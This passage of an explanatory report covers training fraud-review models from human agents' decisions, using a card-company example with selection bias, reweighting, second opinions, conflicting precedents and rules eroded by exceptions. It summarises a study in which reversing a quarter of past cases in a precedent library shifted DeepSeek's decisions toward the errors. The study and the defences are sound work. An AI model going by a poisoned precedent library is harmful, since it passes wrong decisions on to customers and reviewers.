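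| Blocked without review, because both checks forbid them | 87 | 72 | 83% |
| All | 575 | 80 | 13.9% |

A model retrained to reduce false alarms, using only the agents' decisions, would learn that purchases the rules forbid are almost always honest. It might then permit the 72 frauds that both checks now catch. If it permitted all of them, they would reach the agents as conflicts, and agents who stop 80% of bad actions would let about 14 through.

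The company can correct this by checking some cases that never reach an agent and weighting each one in training by 1 divided by the chance that it was checked. Suppose the company picks 29 of the 87 blocked purchases at random and phones the customers. On average, 24 of the 29 would be fraudulent. Each checked purchase counts three times, which restores the 72 fraudulent purchases and returns the estimated share of bad purchases among all purchases that the rules forbid to 13.9%.

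The company needs the phone calls because customers don't dispute payments that never went through. For purchases that both checks permit, customers' disputes and the random sample that agents already review serve the same purpose.

### Wrong answers and conflicting ones

Training a model on agents' approvals carries the same risk as training an alert filter on doctors' overrides, because some of those decisions are wrong. Agents who stop 80% of the 26 bad conflicts approve the other 5 or so. Those are the frauds most likely to fool people, so the model would stop flagging the cases where its flags were most useful.

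Wrong answers do similar damage when used as precedents. Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the decisions in a library of past cases for invented policies. This moved DeepSeek's decisions about 18 points towards the errors, and about 40 points when the errors were in the cases that the search ranked highest. In an extra analysis, the shift was 10 points or less when a second model decided each past case again from its facts before DeepSeek saw it. On the planned measure, which also counts the second model's own mistakes, this check fell short of its target.

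The card company has a better check, because a customer may later dispute the payment. It can keep each approval out of the training data until the usual dispute period has passed, and correct it if a dispute arrives. Precedents can take effect sooner if they are labeled as unconfirmed. The company should also leave out decisions by agents who do badly on seeded cases, at least until somebody has reviewed those decisions.

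Disputes cannot settle cases like the gambler's, where agents may disagree about what is right. Before such a decision applies to other customers, a second agent should decide the case without seeing the first answer. If two agents are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree in 68% of cases, and only about 6% of those agreed answers are wrong. Agents who learned the same bad habit will agree more often and be wrong more often. If 20 decisions per 10,000 purchases became rules or precedents, the second opinions would take about an hour. When the agents disagree, the case should go to the group that handles hard moral cases, and nobody should use either answer as a precedent in the meantime.

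Two saved precedents can also appear to conflict. Suppose one agent allowed a distant tyre purchase and another refused one a week later. If the second agent recorded that the caller failed the security questions, the decisions are consistent, and the company has learned which fact separates them. Without recorded reasons, the decisions seem to contradict each other, and the next agent can follow whichever one they prefer. If nobody can name a relevant difference, someone with authority over the rule should overrule one of them.

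Counting the precedents on each side is a bad way to settle a conflict, because a system that reuses decisions can turn one approval into a hundred precedents. Bindschaedler and colleagues prevent this by requiring every reused decision to cite an original decision made by a person or an authorised rule, not another reused decision.

### Rules worn away by exceptions

Reviews of rule-only conflicts almost always push toward looser rules. Of the 488 cases in the running example, 480 suggest that the rules are too strict. The other 8 show that the rules were right, so they give no reason to change them. Exceptions that each look harmless can add up to a large loss. If each one lets through 2% of the frauds that the rules still catch, 35 exceptions cut the number caught from 80 to about 39. The real loss may be greater, because thieves who find out about an exception can exploit it.

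No single agent will notice this, because each sees only the case at hand. Every rule therefore needs a named owner who approves each exception and is responsible for the combined effect of those exceptions. Before approving one, the owner should run the amended rule on past confirmed frauds and compare the results with those of the original rule and last week's version. The 18 bad purchases among the judgment-only conflicts may also show where a new prohibition is needed.

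The owner should also give every exception an end date. If the owner doesn't renew the exception by then, it lapses and its cases go back to the agents.
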